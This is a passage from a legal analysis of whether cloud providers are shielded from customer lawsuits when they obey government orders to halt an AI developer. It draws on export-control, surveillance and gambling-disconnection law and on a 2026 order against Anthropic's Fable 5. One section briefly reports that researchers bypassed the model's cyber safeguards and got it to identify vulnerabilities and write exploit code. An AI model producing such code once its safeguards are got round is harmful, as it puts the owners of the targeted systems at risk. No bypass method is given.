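The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4801 to 4852) has no equivalent of section 1702(a)(3), and none of its provisions discharges a contract or bars a customer's claim against a company that obeyed an order. Section 4819 makes it unlawful to violate "any regulation, order, license, or other authorization" issued under the Act, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations. The Act's immunity provision concerns witnesses who invoke the privilege against self-incrimination. Section 4821 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review of agencies, which protects the department but not the exporter. The department's Export Administration Regulations don't protect companies from customers' claims either.

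The previous export control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents used IEEPA to keep the regulations in force until 2018. Exporters that obeyed the regulations in those years could therefore invoke IEEPA's liability shield. When Congress gave the regulations their own statute, it did not include that shield.

A provider might still try to invoke IEEPA's liability shield. The Commerce Department continues to list IEEPA among the legal authorities for Part 744 of the regulations, which contains the procedure it used against Anthropic, so a provider could argue that it had relied on a regulation "issued under" IEEPA. The developer would answer that the order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that a general list of authorities should not determine who can sue. The provider should plead the argument if sued, but its lawyers should not rely on it when deciding urgently whether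 to cut off the developer.

| Law | What the company must show | Effect on the customer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, discharge clause | Compliance with a direction under the Act | Ends the obligation, as far as the compliance goes |
| IEEPA, good-faith clause | Good faith, even if the Act did not require the step | Bars liability |
| EU Regulation 269/2014, Article 10 | Good faith; the customer can defeat it by proving negligence | Bars liability for freezing or withholding assets |
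| UK 2018 Act, section 44 | Reasonable belief that it was complying | Bars damages and costs, but probably not the debt |
| US Export Control Reform Act | No shield to invoke | The company depends on its contract and contract law |

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same.

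Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rents it computers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

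Anthropic confirmed that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report. Amazon said only that governments sometimes ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. The evidence strongly supports the claim that Amazon helped prompt the order, but does not show that Amazon asked for it. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

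On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, a person at Anthropic told Axios. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both were offline by about 10 p.m.

The order was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a specified export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security, Commerce has regularly sent them to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned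 of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States because export rules treat the release of controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. American users did not need a licence, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

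Anthropic kept its rented computers, could go on training and continued to sell its other models, so this was not a halt order. But a government had forced a leading developer to withdraw its best products within hours, and the letter contained no details of the security concern.

### What the cloud companies did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud platforms. AWS told customers that Anthropic had "asked us to revoke access" to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's copy of the outage notice, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026), a Microsoft subsidiary, suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant "following Anthropic's announcement".

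AWS did not need a shield against Anthropic, because Anthropic could hardly sue it for doing what Anthropic had requested. An agency that wants to spare providers from lawsuits can therefore send its order to the developer and let the developer instruct the providers. This works only if the developer cooperates, and a reseller's own customers can still complain to the reseller.

AWS and GitHub had good reason to act quickly even though the letter went to Anthropic. Section 4819 also makes it unlawful to cause someone else's violation, and the regulations forbid companies from servicing a transaction they know breaks the rules. A platform that kept supplying Fable 5 to users in Canada after reading Anthropic's statement would have taken a serious risk.

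If Commerce had instead written to the provider and forbidden it to give foreign nationals access to a developer's cluster, the provider would not know which of the developer's engineers were foreign. It might therefore suspend the whole account, as Anthropic did with its users. Under IEEPA, the provider could rely on *Nia* as a good defence to a claim that it had cut off more access than the order required. Under the 2018 Act, it would need a suspension clause or the defence of impracticability, and the developer would ask why the provider had not requested a list of American staff.

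### Was the order lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One was Commerce's previously unused power under the 2018 Act to place interim controls on emerging technology. The other was a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a ban on access by every foreign national.

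Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. Export rules fit model weights best, because anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run a copy. But customers who send prompts to Fable never receive the weights. Rozenshtein suggested that the government might treat some of Fable's answers as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon.

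The government's case is weakest on remote access. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

The government could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, points out that showing a foreigner in the United States an ordinary program's machine-readable code is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

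The critics have the better argument about remote access, but a provider could not have settled the question on a Friday evening. Six days later, four members of Congress were still asking for the order's legal basis in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped a public notice process that the 2018 Act requires. The four included Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the *AI Kill Switch Act*.

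### The lifting on 30 June

Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, in a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained restricted.

On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments, according to DW. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after the models had been unavailable for about 18 days. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon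 Bedrock* (2026) shows that Fable 5 was back on Amazon's platform the same day.

### The customers' claims

A business that had built Fable 5 into its products could have sued Anthropic for breach of contract. Anthropic would have relied on its contract terms and on the government's order. Its defence was strong where the users were foreign, because the letter required a licence to serve them and Anthropic did not have one. American customers had a better argument, since the letter did not prohibit serving them. Anthropic could answer that it could not safely separate American from foreign users in a few hours, and that it risked prosecution for a mistake. That answer would have been weaker by the third week, at least against business customers that could have vouched for their own staff.

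Most customers' losses were probably too small or too hard to prove to justify a lawsuit. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max plans*. Even if the plan's entire value had come from Fable 5, a subscriber would have lost about $120 over the 18 days without it. Businesses could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that they might first have to check their own customer commitments and regulatory duties. No customer lawsuit against Anthropic over the shutdown appears to have become public; the one The Next Web described was about usage limits.

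One customer, the San Jose legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government after its developers in Canada lost access to the model they worked with. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

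Legion's complaint asserted a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), but Legion cited that right to show how the government had harmed it. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Commerce could lawfully send the letter.

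## Immunities for companies that assist surveillance

Surveillance law protects companies that obey the government far better than export control law does. Since the 1970s Congress has given telephone and internet companies several kinds of protection when they help officials read messages or obtain customer records. How much protection a company gets depends largely on the document the official presents. Under some of these statutes the government also pays the company, and some let the company challenge the demand before a judge. A cloud provider would want much the same from a halt statute. But these laws protect companies that help the government carry out surveillance, whereas a halt order requires a provider to cut off its own customer.

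### Court orders and good faith

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 controls when companies may disclose their customers' emails, files and account records. Section 2703(e) of title 18 of the U.S. Code bars lawsuits against a provider of "wire or electronic communication service" for giving "information, facilities, or assistance" in accordance with a court order, warrant, subpoena, statutory authorisation or certification under the Act. A provider that hands over more than a warrant covers loses this protection.

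Section 2703(e) names only communication services, although the Act elsewhere also mentions "remote computing service", its term for storage and processing sold to the public. Microsoft runs email, a communication service, as well as renting out chips. CoreWeave mostly rents out chips, so it might have to argue that it is one of the "other specified persons" in the section.

A company outside section 2703(e) can still invoke section 2707(e), which makes good-faith reliance on a court order, a grand jury subpoena or a statutory authorisation a "complete defense" to any civil or criminal action under the Act "or any other law" (U.S. Code, 2019). The defence does not depend on what kind of service the company sells, and it can succeed easily when a judge has signed the order. In *Bansal v. Microsoft Hotmail* (2008), for example, the Third Circuit called a prisoner's claim against Microsoft under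 the Act meritless, partly because the Act exempts everyone who acts under a court order.

Faulty orders are harder cases. In 2003 two police detectives in Connecticut were trying to identify the sender of an anonymous political email. They faxed America Online (AOL) a warrant form that no judge had signed, and AOL gave them the name of its customer, Clifton Freedman. A federal judge in Connecticut later held that the detectives had broken the law. In *Freedman v. America Online* (2004), the claim against the company, a judge in Virginia declined to make a violation depend on whether AOL had meant to break the law. He reasoned that requiring such intent would make the good-faith defence superfluous, in a passage quoted in *§ 8.04 Civil Violations (Section 2707)*, a chapter of a legal treatise. On this view, a company that deliberately hands over data without valid process has violated the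 Act and must prove its good faith to escape liability.

In *Sams v. Yahoo* (2013), the Ninth Circuit explained what good faith requires. Yahoo had given a customer's account details to Georgia prosecutors under grand jury subpoenas. The customer sued, arguing that the subpoenas had no force in California, where Yahoo is based. The court upheld the dismissal of her suit. It held that a company has the good-faith defence if the subpoena looks valid on its face and nothing irregular puts the company on notice of a problem, unless the company actually knew that the subpoena was invalid.

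Under that test, a missing signature should count heavily against a company because anyone who reads the form can see it, but a hidden flaw in a Georgia prosecutor's jurisdiction should not. A lawyer with three hours can apply the test because she has to read the document carefully but does not have to settle the underlying law. The test protects companies more than *Yearsley*, which depends on the government's actual authority, and less than section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which does not require good faith.

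The Act also lets a company disclose information without an order if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services* (2017), a federal appeals court protected Verizon after it released a man's phone records to an officer who had certified such an emergency. A cloud provider could therefore tell an agency about a developer's training run based on the 11 p.m. call, if it believed in good faith that lives were at risk.

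### A certificate instead of a judge

Under section 2511(2)(a)(ii) of the Wiretap Act (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023), an official's written certification can replace a court order for live interception of calls and messages. The Attorney General, or another official the Act specifies, must certify that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the government has met all statutory requirements, and that it needs the company's help. The certificate must also describe the help and state how long it will last. Since 2008, a certificate for foreign intelligence that relies on a statute has also had to identify the provision.

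A company that follows the certificate's terms is immune from suit, as are its employees and agents and any landlord or custodian who has received a certificate. In return, the company must keep the surveillance secret unless legal process requires disclosure, and it must notify the Attorney General or the relevant prosecutor before disclosing it. A data centre's landlord would want a halt statute to give it the same immunity.

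The certificate makes the official responsible for the legal judgement. The company's lawyer only has to check that it contains the required statements, not that they are true. This would suit a lawyer who receives a government letter at midnight, but it also means that an official who is wrong about the law can still get the company's help.

### Section 702

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can send an American communications company a written directive requiring it to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. The company has a right to object. If it obeys, nobody can sue it for doing so, and the government pays for its help at the prevailing rate.

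A company that objects to a directive can ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to change or cancel it. A judge has five days to reject a frivolous petition and normally 30 more to decide a serious one. If a company neither obeys nor objects, the government can ask the court to compel it. Yahoo challenged directives under a temporary predecessor of section 702 and lost in 2008. During the appeal, the government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day, so it had to start complying before the appeals court ruled.

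In 2024 Congress widened the definition of companies that may have to assist surveillance. It now covers most data centre operators, because it includes any service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications, apart from businesses such as hotels and restaurants.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Companies must still comply with the directives until then. Some lawmakers feared that companies would go to court over the lapse, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress, but Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without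 major reforms.

The U.S. Congress made the repeal subject to transition rules that keep existing directives in force until they expire and preserve companies' immunity for obeying them. Title I of the Defense Production Act has no similarly clear rule for a shutdown directive still in force when the title lapses.

| What the official produces | What the company supplies | Protection | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
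| A request in a life-threatening emergency | Information | Defence if it acted in good faith | Reasonable costs |
| A warrant, subpoena or order under the Stored Communications Act | Information | No lawsuit if it keeps to the terms; good-faith defence if the order is faulty | Reasonable costs, including necessary disruption |
| A court order or written certificate under the Wiretap Act | Help with interception | No lawsuit if it keeps to the terms | Reasonable expenses under a court order |
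| A section 702 directive | Help with collecting foreign intelligence | No lawsuit if it keeps to the terms | Prevailing rate |

### The suits against the telephone companies

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without court orders, and telephone companies helped. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. A few weeks later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T in San Francisco on behalf of the company's customers. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about a secret room in an AT&T building where, he said, equipment copied internet traffic. Customers brought dozens of similar suits against AT&T, Verizon and other companies, and most went to one judge, Vaughn Walker.

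The Wiretap Act allows a court to award each victim $10,000 or more, so a class of one million customers could have claimed $10 billion from the companies. The government claimed that the whole subject was a state secret, so the companies could not show what officials had told them. In July 2006 Walker refused to dismiss *Hepting v. AT&T*. He held that AT&T could not seriously claim that a reasonable company would have thought the alleged dragnet was lawful.

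The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that the companies had received letters at regular intervals, each stating that the President had authorised the programme. All but one also stated that the Attorney General had found it lawful. The exception, which covered less than 60 days, relied on the President's counsel for that finding.

Congress rescued the companies in July 2008. The procedure is in section 1885a of title 50, part of the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*. A court must promptly dismiss a suit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies any one of the following:

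1. A FISA court order directed the help.
2. The company had a written certificate under the Wiretap Act, or a similar one under the law on national security letters, which demand customer records.
3. The company had a FISA directive, such as one under section 702.
4. The help took place between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, as part of an activity that the President had authorised to detect or prevent terrorist attacks. The company must also have received a written request or directive, from the Attorney General or the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency, stating that the President had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful".
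5. The company did not help at all.

Only the fourth ground is retroactive, and the others still apply to new suits. The fourth doesn't specify who must have determined that the activity was lawful, so it covers even the letter that relied on the President's counsel.

The judge must accept the certification if substantial evidence supports it, which is a lenient test. If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge examines the evidence in secret and without the customers. In the public ruling, the judge can then disclose whether the case is dismissed and which legal standards applied, but not which of the five grounds the Attorney General used, so a customer can lose without learning whether the company had a court order, had a letter or had given no help.

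Only the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General can sign the certification. Either side can immediately appeal a ruling on dismissal, so a company that wrongly loses does not have to go through a trial first, unlike GEO with its *Yearsley* defence. The 2008 law also bars states from investigating or punishing a company over its alleged help with surveillance.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the customers' suits in June 2009. The customers argued on appeal that Congress had given the Attorney General its own power to decide which lawsuits should survive, and that secret evidence denied them a fair hearing. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments in December 2011. It held that Congress had given the Attorney General clear enough standards, and that judges still had a meaningful, if limited, role in reviewing his decisions.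 The court also noted that the customers could sue the government, and on the same day it revived such a suit, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. But state secrets hindered that case too, and it ended in 2022 without a trial.

### Should Congress have forgiven them?

The companies' supporters argued that the companies had acted in a national emergency on written assurances from senior officials. The companies could not read the classified legal opinions behind those assurances, and secrecy kept them from defending themselves in court. Supporters also argued that the customers' complaint was really against the government, and that if Congress left the companies liable for billions of dollars, the next company would refuse to help without a court order, even when a delay of hours mattered.

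Critics answered that the law already fully protected companies that had a court order or a proper certificate, so only companies that had accepted something less needed immunity. Qwest, another telephone company, refused to hand over call records without legal process. Companies that expect immunity have less reason to refuse such requests, and Congress had a reason for wanting them to insist on paperwork. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams, and FISA was partly a response to that kind of arrangement.

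The critics are right about most of the period. A telephone company could reasonably accept a letter in October 2001, when nobody knew whether another attack was coming. By 2005 its lawyers had had four years to ask why the government still had no court order. The 2008 law gave companies the same immunity for both years. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed a better solution, making the government the defendant in the companies' place. That would have spared the companies without ending their customers' lawsuits, but the Senate voted it down.

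A cloud provider that cut off Anthropic after Hegseth's post in February 2026 might have hoped that Congress would grant it immunity too, but it would have been unwise to plan on that. The telephone companies spent two and a half years in court before Congress acted, and the litigation continued until the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' last appeal in 2012. The provider would also have had only a post on X to rely on, while the telephone companies had letters stating that the programme was lawful.

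### Is switching off a customer "assistance"?

If a provider suspends a developer because of the midnight letter and the developer sues, the provider might argue that it gave the government "assistance", since officials wanted the cluster off and could not turn it off themselves. The 2008 law offers some support for this argument because it defines assistance as information, facilities "or another form of assistance". In everyday English, someone who turns off a machine at an official's request has assisted the official.

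The argument probably fails. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it, and those items, information and facilities, are things a company supplies so that officials can watch someone. A bigger obstacle is that all these immunities depend on a document that a surveillance statute authorises. Orders under the Stored Communications Act compel companies to disclose or preserve data, Wiretap Act certificates support interception, and section 702 directives support collecting foreign intelligence. None of them can require a shutdown. Section 1885a also covers only help to the intelligence community, which doesn't include the Commerce Department. Congress has written separate laws to protect companies that disconnect customers, which suggests it doesn't regard disconnection as help with surveillance.

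Section 2707(e) gives the provider its best chance. The words "any other law" are broad enough to cover a contract claim, and "a court warrant or order" is not expressly limited to orders under the Act. If a federal judge ordered the suspension, the provider could argue that its good-faith reliance on the order was a complete defence. A court might well hold that a defence in a privacy statute covers only claims about access to data, but a provider under such an order would normally have the defence of impracticability too.

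An agency's letter is not a court order, so the provider would have to argue that it is a "statutory authorization", and no statute authorises halts. If Congress passes a halt statute, section 2707(e) might give providers some protection even if the new law contains no shield. But that argument is uncertain, and providers should not have to depend on it when one sentence in the new statute would settle the matter.

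These laws cover parts of a halt. An agency that stops a training run will probably also want the logs, the engineers' messages and perhaps the saved model. The Stored Communications Act covers stored material that a customer transmitted to a computing service or that the service created by processing such transmissions. That arguably includes a model trained on data the developer uploaded. If so, a warrant could require the provider to hand over a copy of the model, and the provider could rely on the good-faith defence if the developer sued.

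Without going to a judge, an agency can also ask a provider to preserve evidence. The provider must then take "all necessary steps" to keep the records it has, initially for 90 days and for another 90 if the agency asks again. Section 2707(e) expressly protects providers that rely on such a request in good faith.

An official without power to order a halt might use a preservation request instead. Training runs often overwrite older saved versions of the model, so the official could suggest that the provider has to stop the run to keep the evidence. The provider should copy the files and leave the run going. If copying would have preserved the evidence, stopping the cluster was unnecessary, and the developer would have a good argument that the suspension fell outside the defence.

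### Paying for the disruption

Of the shields discussed so far, Section 2706 of the Stored Communications Act comes closest to paying a provider for downtime. An agency that obtains communications or records must pay the reasonably necessary costs of finding, assembling and copying them. Under the statute, these include "any costs due to necessary disruption of normal operations" of the service that stores the information. If the agency and provider cannot agree on the amount, a court sets it. Agencies normally do not have to pay for telephone companies' call records and listings.

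Suppose a warrant requires a copy of the saved model from the midnight cluster, and the provider has to take the cluster's 50,000 chips out of service for four hours to make it. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the provider could ask for $500,000 in lost rent on top of its engineers' time. The government might reply that lost rent is not a cost "directly incurred", but the provider has the better argument, because most of what a rental business loses in a disruption is rent. If the same cluster were halted for 30 days, the provider could not use the section to recover the $90 million in lost rent, since the halt would not be a means of obtaining information.

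The wording of a payment clause can greatly affect how much a company is paid. The Wiretap Act used to provide for paying telephone companies "at the prevailing rates", which can include a profit. Congress changed this in 1986 to "reasonable expenses incurred", according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code (2006), while section 702 uses the prevailing rate. If the government ordered a cloud provider to cut off an AI developer, the prevailing rate would be the rent on the idle chips, whereas expenses might be little more than an engineer's wages for the night.

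The Stored Communications Act also lets a provider object to an order before spending money to comply. The provider can promptly ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if the records requested are unusually voluminous or if complying would otherwise be an undue burden.

### The 2015 cybersecurity act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that volunteer information. If a company follows the Act's rules, it cannot be sued for monitoring its own computer systems for cybersecurity purposes, or those of someone who has consented in writing. It also cannot be sued for sharing defensive measures or "cyber threat indicators", such as the signature of an attack or the details of a security flaw.

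A provider could use this protection if a developer's model began probing other customers' networks. It could send the technical details to the Department of Homeland Security, and the developer could not sue it for doing so. An ordinary training run is not a cyber threat, even if the finished model might be dangerous, so the Act usually would not protect a report about it.

A company also generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's official channel to get immunity for sharing information with the federal government. In June, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Parts of his report may well have counted as a threat indicator, but the conversation probably did not qualify for immunity because it took place outside that channel.

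The Act does not protect a provider that then cuts the developer off. It authorises companies to use defensive measures on their own systems, which could include blocking an attack, but it bars lawsuits only over monitoring and sharing. The definition of a defensive measure also excludes anything that makes another party's system unusable without consent. A provider that suspends an attacking model would have to rely on its contract, which usually allows suspension for a security threat.

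Congress has struggled to keep even this limited protection in force. The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, during the government shutdown. Congress revived it in November for less than three months, and later extended it to the end of September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses. The stopgap spending law of September 2026 extended the Act again, to 11 December (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Title I of the Defense Production Act expires the same day.

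A coalition of 35 industry groups is asking Congress for a longer renewal of the cyber information-sharing law (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal and hope to get it passed in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

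If the Act lapses again, a company keeps its protection for what it shared before the lapse. A provider that spots an attack afterwards, for example on 12 December, would have no such assurance, and its lawyers might reasonably tell it to wait or to share less.

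## Laws that protect companies for cutting a customer off

The closest American match to a liability shield for companies that obey halt orders is a 1961 law that requires telephone companies to cut off illegal bookmakers. It protects the company from damages and lets the customer go to court to keep service. Other disconnection laws, in the United States and abroad, give the customer much less protection.

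### The gambling disconnection statute

Section 1084(d) of title 18, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to common carriers, which are companies, such as telephone companies, that must serve the public on equal terms. If a federal, state or local law enforcement agency notifies a carrier in writing that a customer is using or will use a line to send or receive gambling information illegally, the carrier must stop leasing or maintaining the line after giving the customer reasonable notice. The carrier owes no damages or penalties for anything it does to comply with the agency's notice. The customer can still ask a court or agency to keep the line on or restore it.

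Congress had first considered punishing telephone companies that knowingly leased lines for gambling. Instead, it required them to disconnect the lines and shielded them from liability for doing so, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained in *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1963). The judges thought this reasonable because telephone companies are less able than the police to investigate their customers. Cloud providers are in much the same position, since they know how many chips a developer is using but often not what it is training or why officials think the model is dangerous.

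Telephone News System ran a phone line that played recorded horse-racing information. On 25 April 1962 an Assistant Attorney General wrote to Illinois Bell that the line was carrying illegal gambling information, and suggested giving the customer five days' notice. Illinois Bell set a cut-off date of 5 May. The customer sued on 4 May, and a judge ordered the company to keep the service on while the court considered the case.

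The government's letter contained no evidence, and the court did not require any at that stage. But once the customer sued, the defendants had to prove that illegal use was more likely than not. The government joined the case and supplied the proof, mainly testimony from a professional gambler whom lawyers questioned after the suit began. The customer lost, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1964.

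Judge Hubert Will agreed with the result but called the case "exceedingly troublesome". The letter had accused the customer of breaking federal law, yet the government proved only a violation of an Illinois statute. The maximum fine for a first offence under that statute was $500, whereas losing its telephones would put the customer out of business. Will's objection also applies to a halt, since a long suspension could cost a developer far more than any fine.

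The government's evidence also has to be recent. In *DiGiacomo v. Diamond State Telephone Company* (1973), a federal prosecutor in Delaware asked for a phone line to be disconnected in February 1973, but an FBI agent's affidavit described gambling calls only up to May 1972. The federal district court there granted a preliminary injunction because there was no evidence that anyone was still using the line illegally or would do so again. An agency that halted a training run because of tests on an older version of the model could face the same objection.

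Judges have been less strict about the agency's paperwork. In *Tollin v. Diamond State Telephone Co.* (1968), an earlier case from the same Delaware court, the state's Attorney General sent four notices over seven years about a sports information service. In the last one, the Attorney General told the telephone company that the "original directive" was in effect and that it could end all service immediately, without mentioning gambling or section 1084(d). The court read this notice together with the earlier ones and dismissed the customer's claim for damages. It thought the customer should have asked for an injunction in the nine days between the company's warning and the disconnection.

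The carrier will therefore probably keep its protection even if the agency's letter is badly drafted. If the agency's evidence is weak, a judge can still block or reverse the disconnection, but only if the customer takes the case to court.

### A money-transfer customer with one day's notice

The ruling most favorable to companies is *Cheyenne Sales, Ltd. v. Western Union Financial Services International* (1998), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Cheyenne, a Jamaican company, had told Western Union it was a garment wholesaler, but its only business was receiving money through Western Union's payment service. It admitted a "symbiotic relationship" with a sports betting firm.

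Florida's Attorney General asked Western Union to drop Cheyenne voluntarily. On 22 December 1997, Western Union signed an agreement to block payments from Florida. The same day, it told Cheyenne that it would block payments from the whole United States starting on 23 December. The contract required 30 days' notice. Cheyenne said it was losing $1,500 a day, so Western Union calculated that it could owe at most $43,500 for the 29 missing days. The court held that section 1084(d) barred even that claim, and it refused to order Western Union to restore the service.

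Western Union had not followed the statute closely. The Attorney General had asked for voluntary cooperation, and one day is hardly reasonable notice under a 30-day contract. The judge called the notice defective but did not think the defect justified restoring the service. Cheyenne's admitted link to gambling probably weakened its case. In *DiGiacomo*, by contrast, the court said the customers could not recover damages because the telephone company had given reasonable notice, which implies that a carrier that gives no notice might owe damages. That is the better reading of the statute, since a carrier that skips a required step has not complied with it.

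The judge also read the scope of the protection broadly. Western Union cut off service in fifty states although Florida's agreement covered only one, and the judge accepted this because section 1084(d) requires a carrier to discontinue service "without limitation". A provider that had switched off 100,000 accelerators under an order for 60,000 could cite that passage. The developer would answer that the statute refers to a particular facility being used illegally, and that the other 40,000 accelerators were a different facility.

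### Disconnecting first and arguing later

The judges in *Telephone News* thought it fair to take away the customer's claim for damages, partly because the notice period gave it time to go to court. They contrasted the federal law with a Delaware statute that a state court had struck down in 1960. That statute required utilities to cancel a suspected gambler's contract when law enforcement asked in writing, and it protected the utilities from damages, but it did not require notice to the customer or reserve a right to go to court.

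A developer cut off by the midnight letter would have little chance of getting to a judge in time, so the reasoning in *Telephone News* would not support a shield that barred it from recovering damages. The government would have to rely on cases that let officials act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards.

In one such case, Houston's police chief sent Southwestern Bell a copy of Penelope Hatteras's federal indictment for promoting prostitution in September 1984 and asked it to disconnect five numbers. The company disconnected those and two others, and mailed her notice a day later. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *Hatteras v. Southwestern Bell Telephone Company* (1985) that she had no right to a hearing beforehand, because the indictment made a mistake relatively unlikely and the public had an interest in stopping continuing crime. An unexplained letter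 from an agency gives much less assurance against a mistake than an indictment does.

*Hatteras* also shows a risk for providers. The plaintiff sued under a civil rights law that can reach private parties who act jointly with state officials. Southwestern Bell's own rules called for disconnection at the request of the police, and she alleged that the police made such requests routinely. The court said these facts raised a genuine question about whether the company had acted for the state, but it did not have to decide. The civil rights law does not normally apply to federal action, but a provider that routinely suspended developers at a state's request could face a similar claim.

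### Why the gambling law does not cover cloud providers

In April 2009, Minnesota tried to apply section 1084(d) to the internet by asking 11 internet service providers to block 200 gambling sites (Svensson, 2009, *Novel effort in Minnesota seeks ISP gambling block*). John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that internet providers are not common carriers. He added that the law seemed to concern telephone companies that deal directly with a bet-taker, whereas these sites were overseas. A gambling trade group sued, and the state withdrew its request in June in return for an end to the lawsuit (MPR News, 2009, *Minnesota drops effort to block online gambling*), so no court ruled on whether section 1084(d) applied to internet providers.

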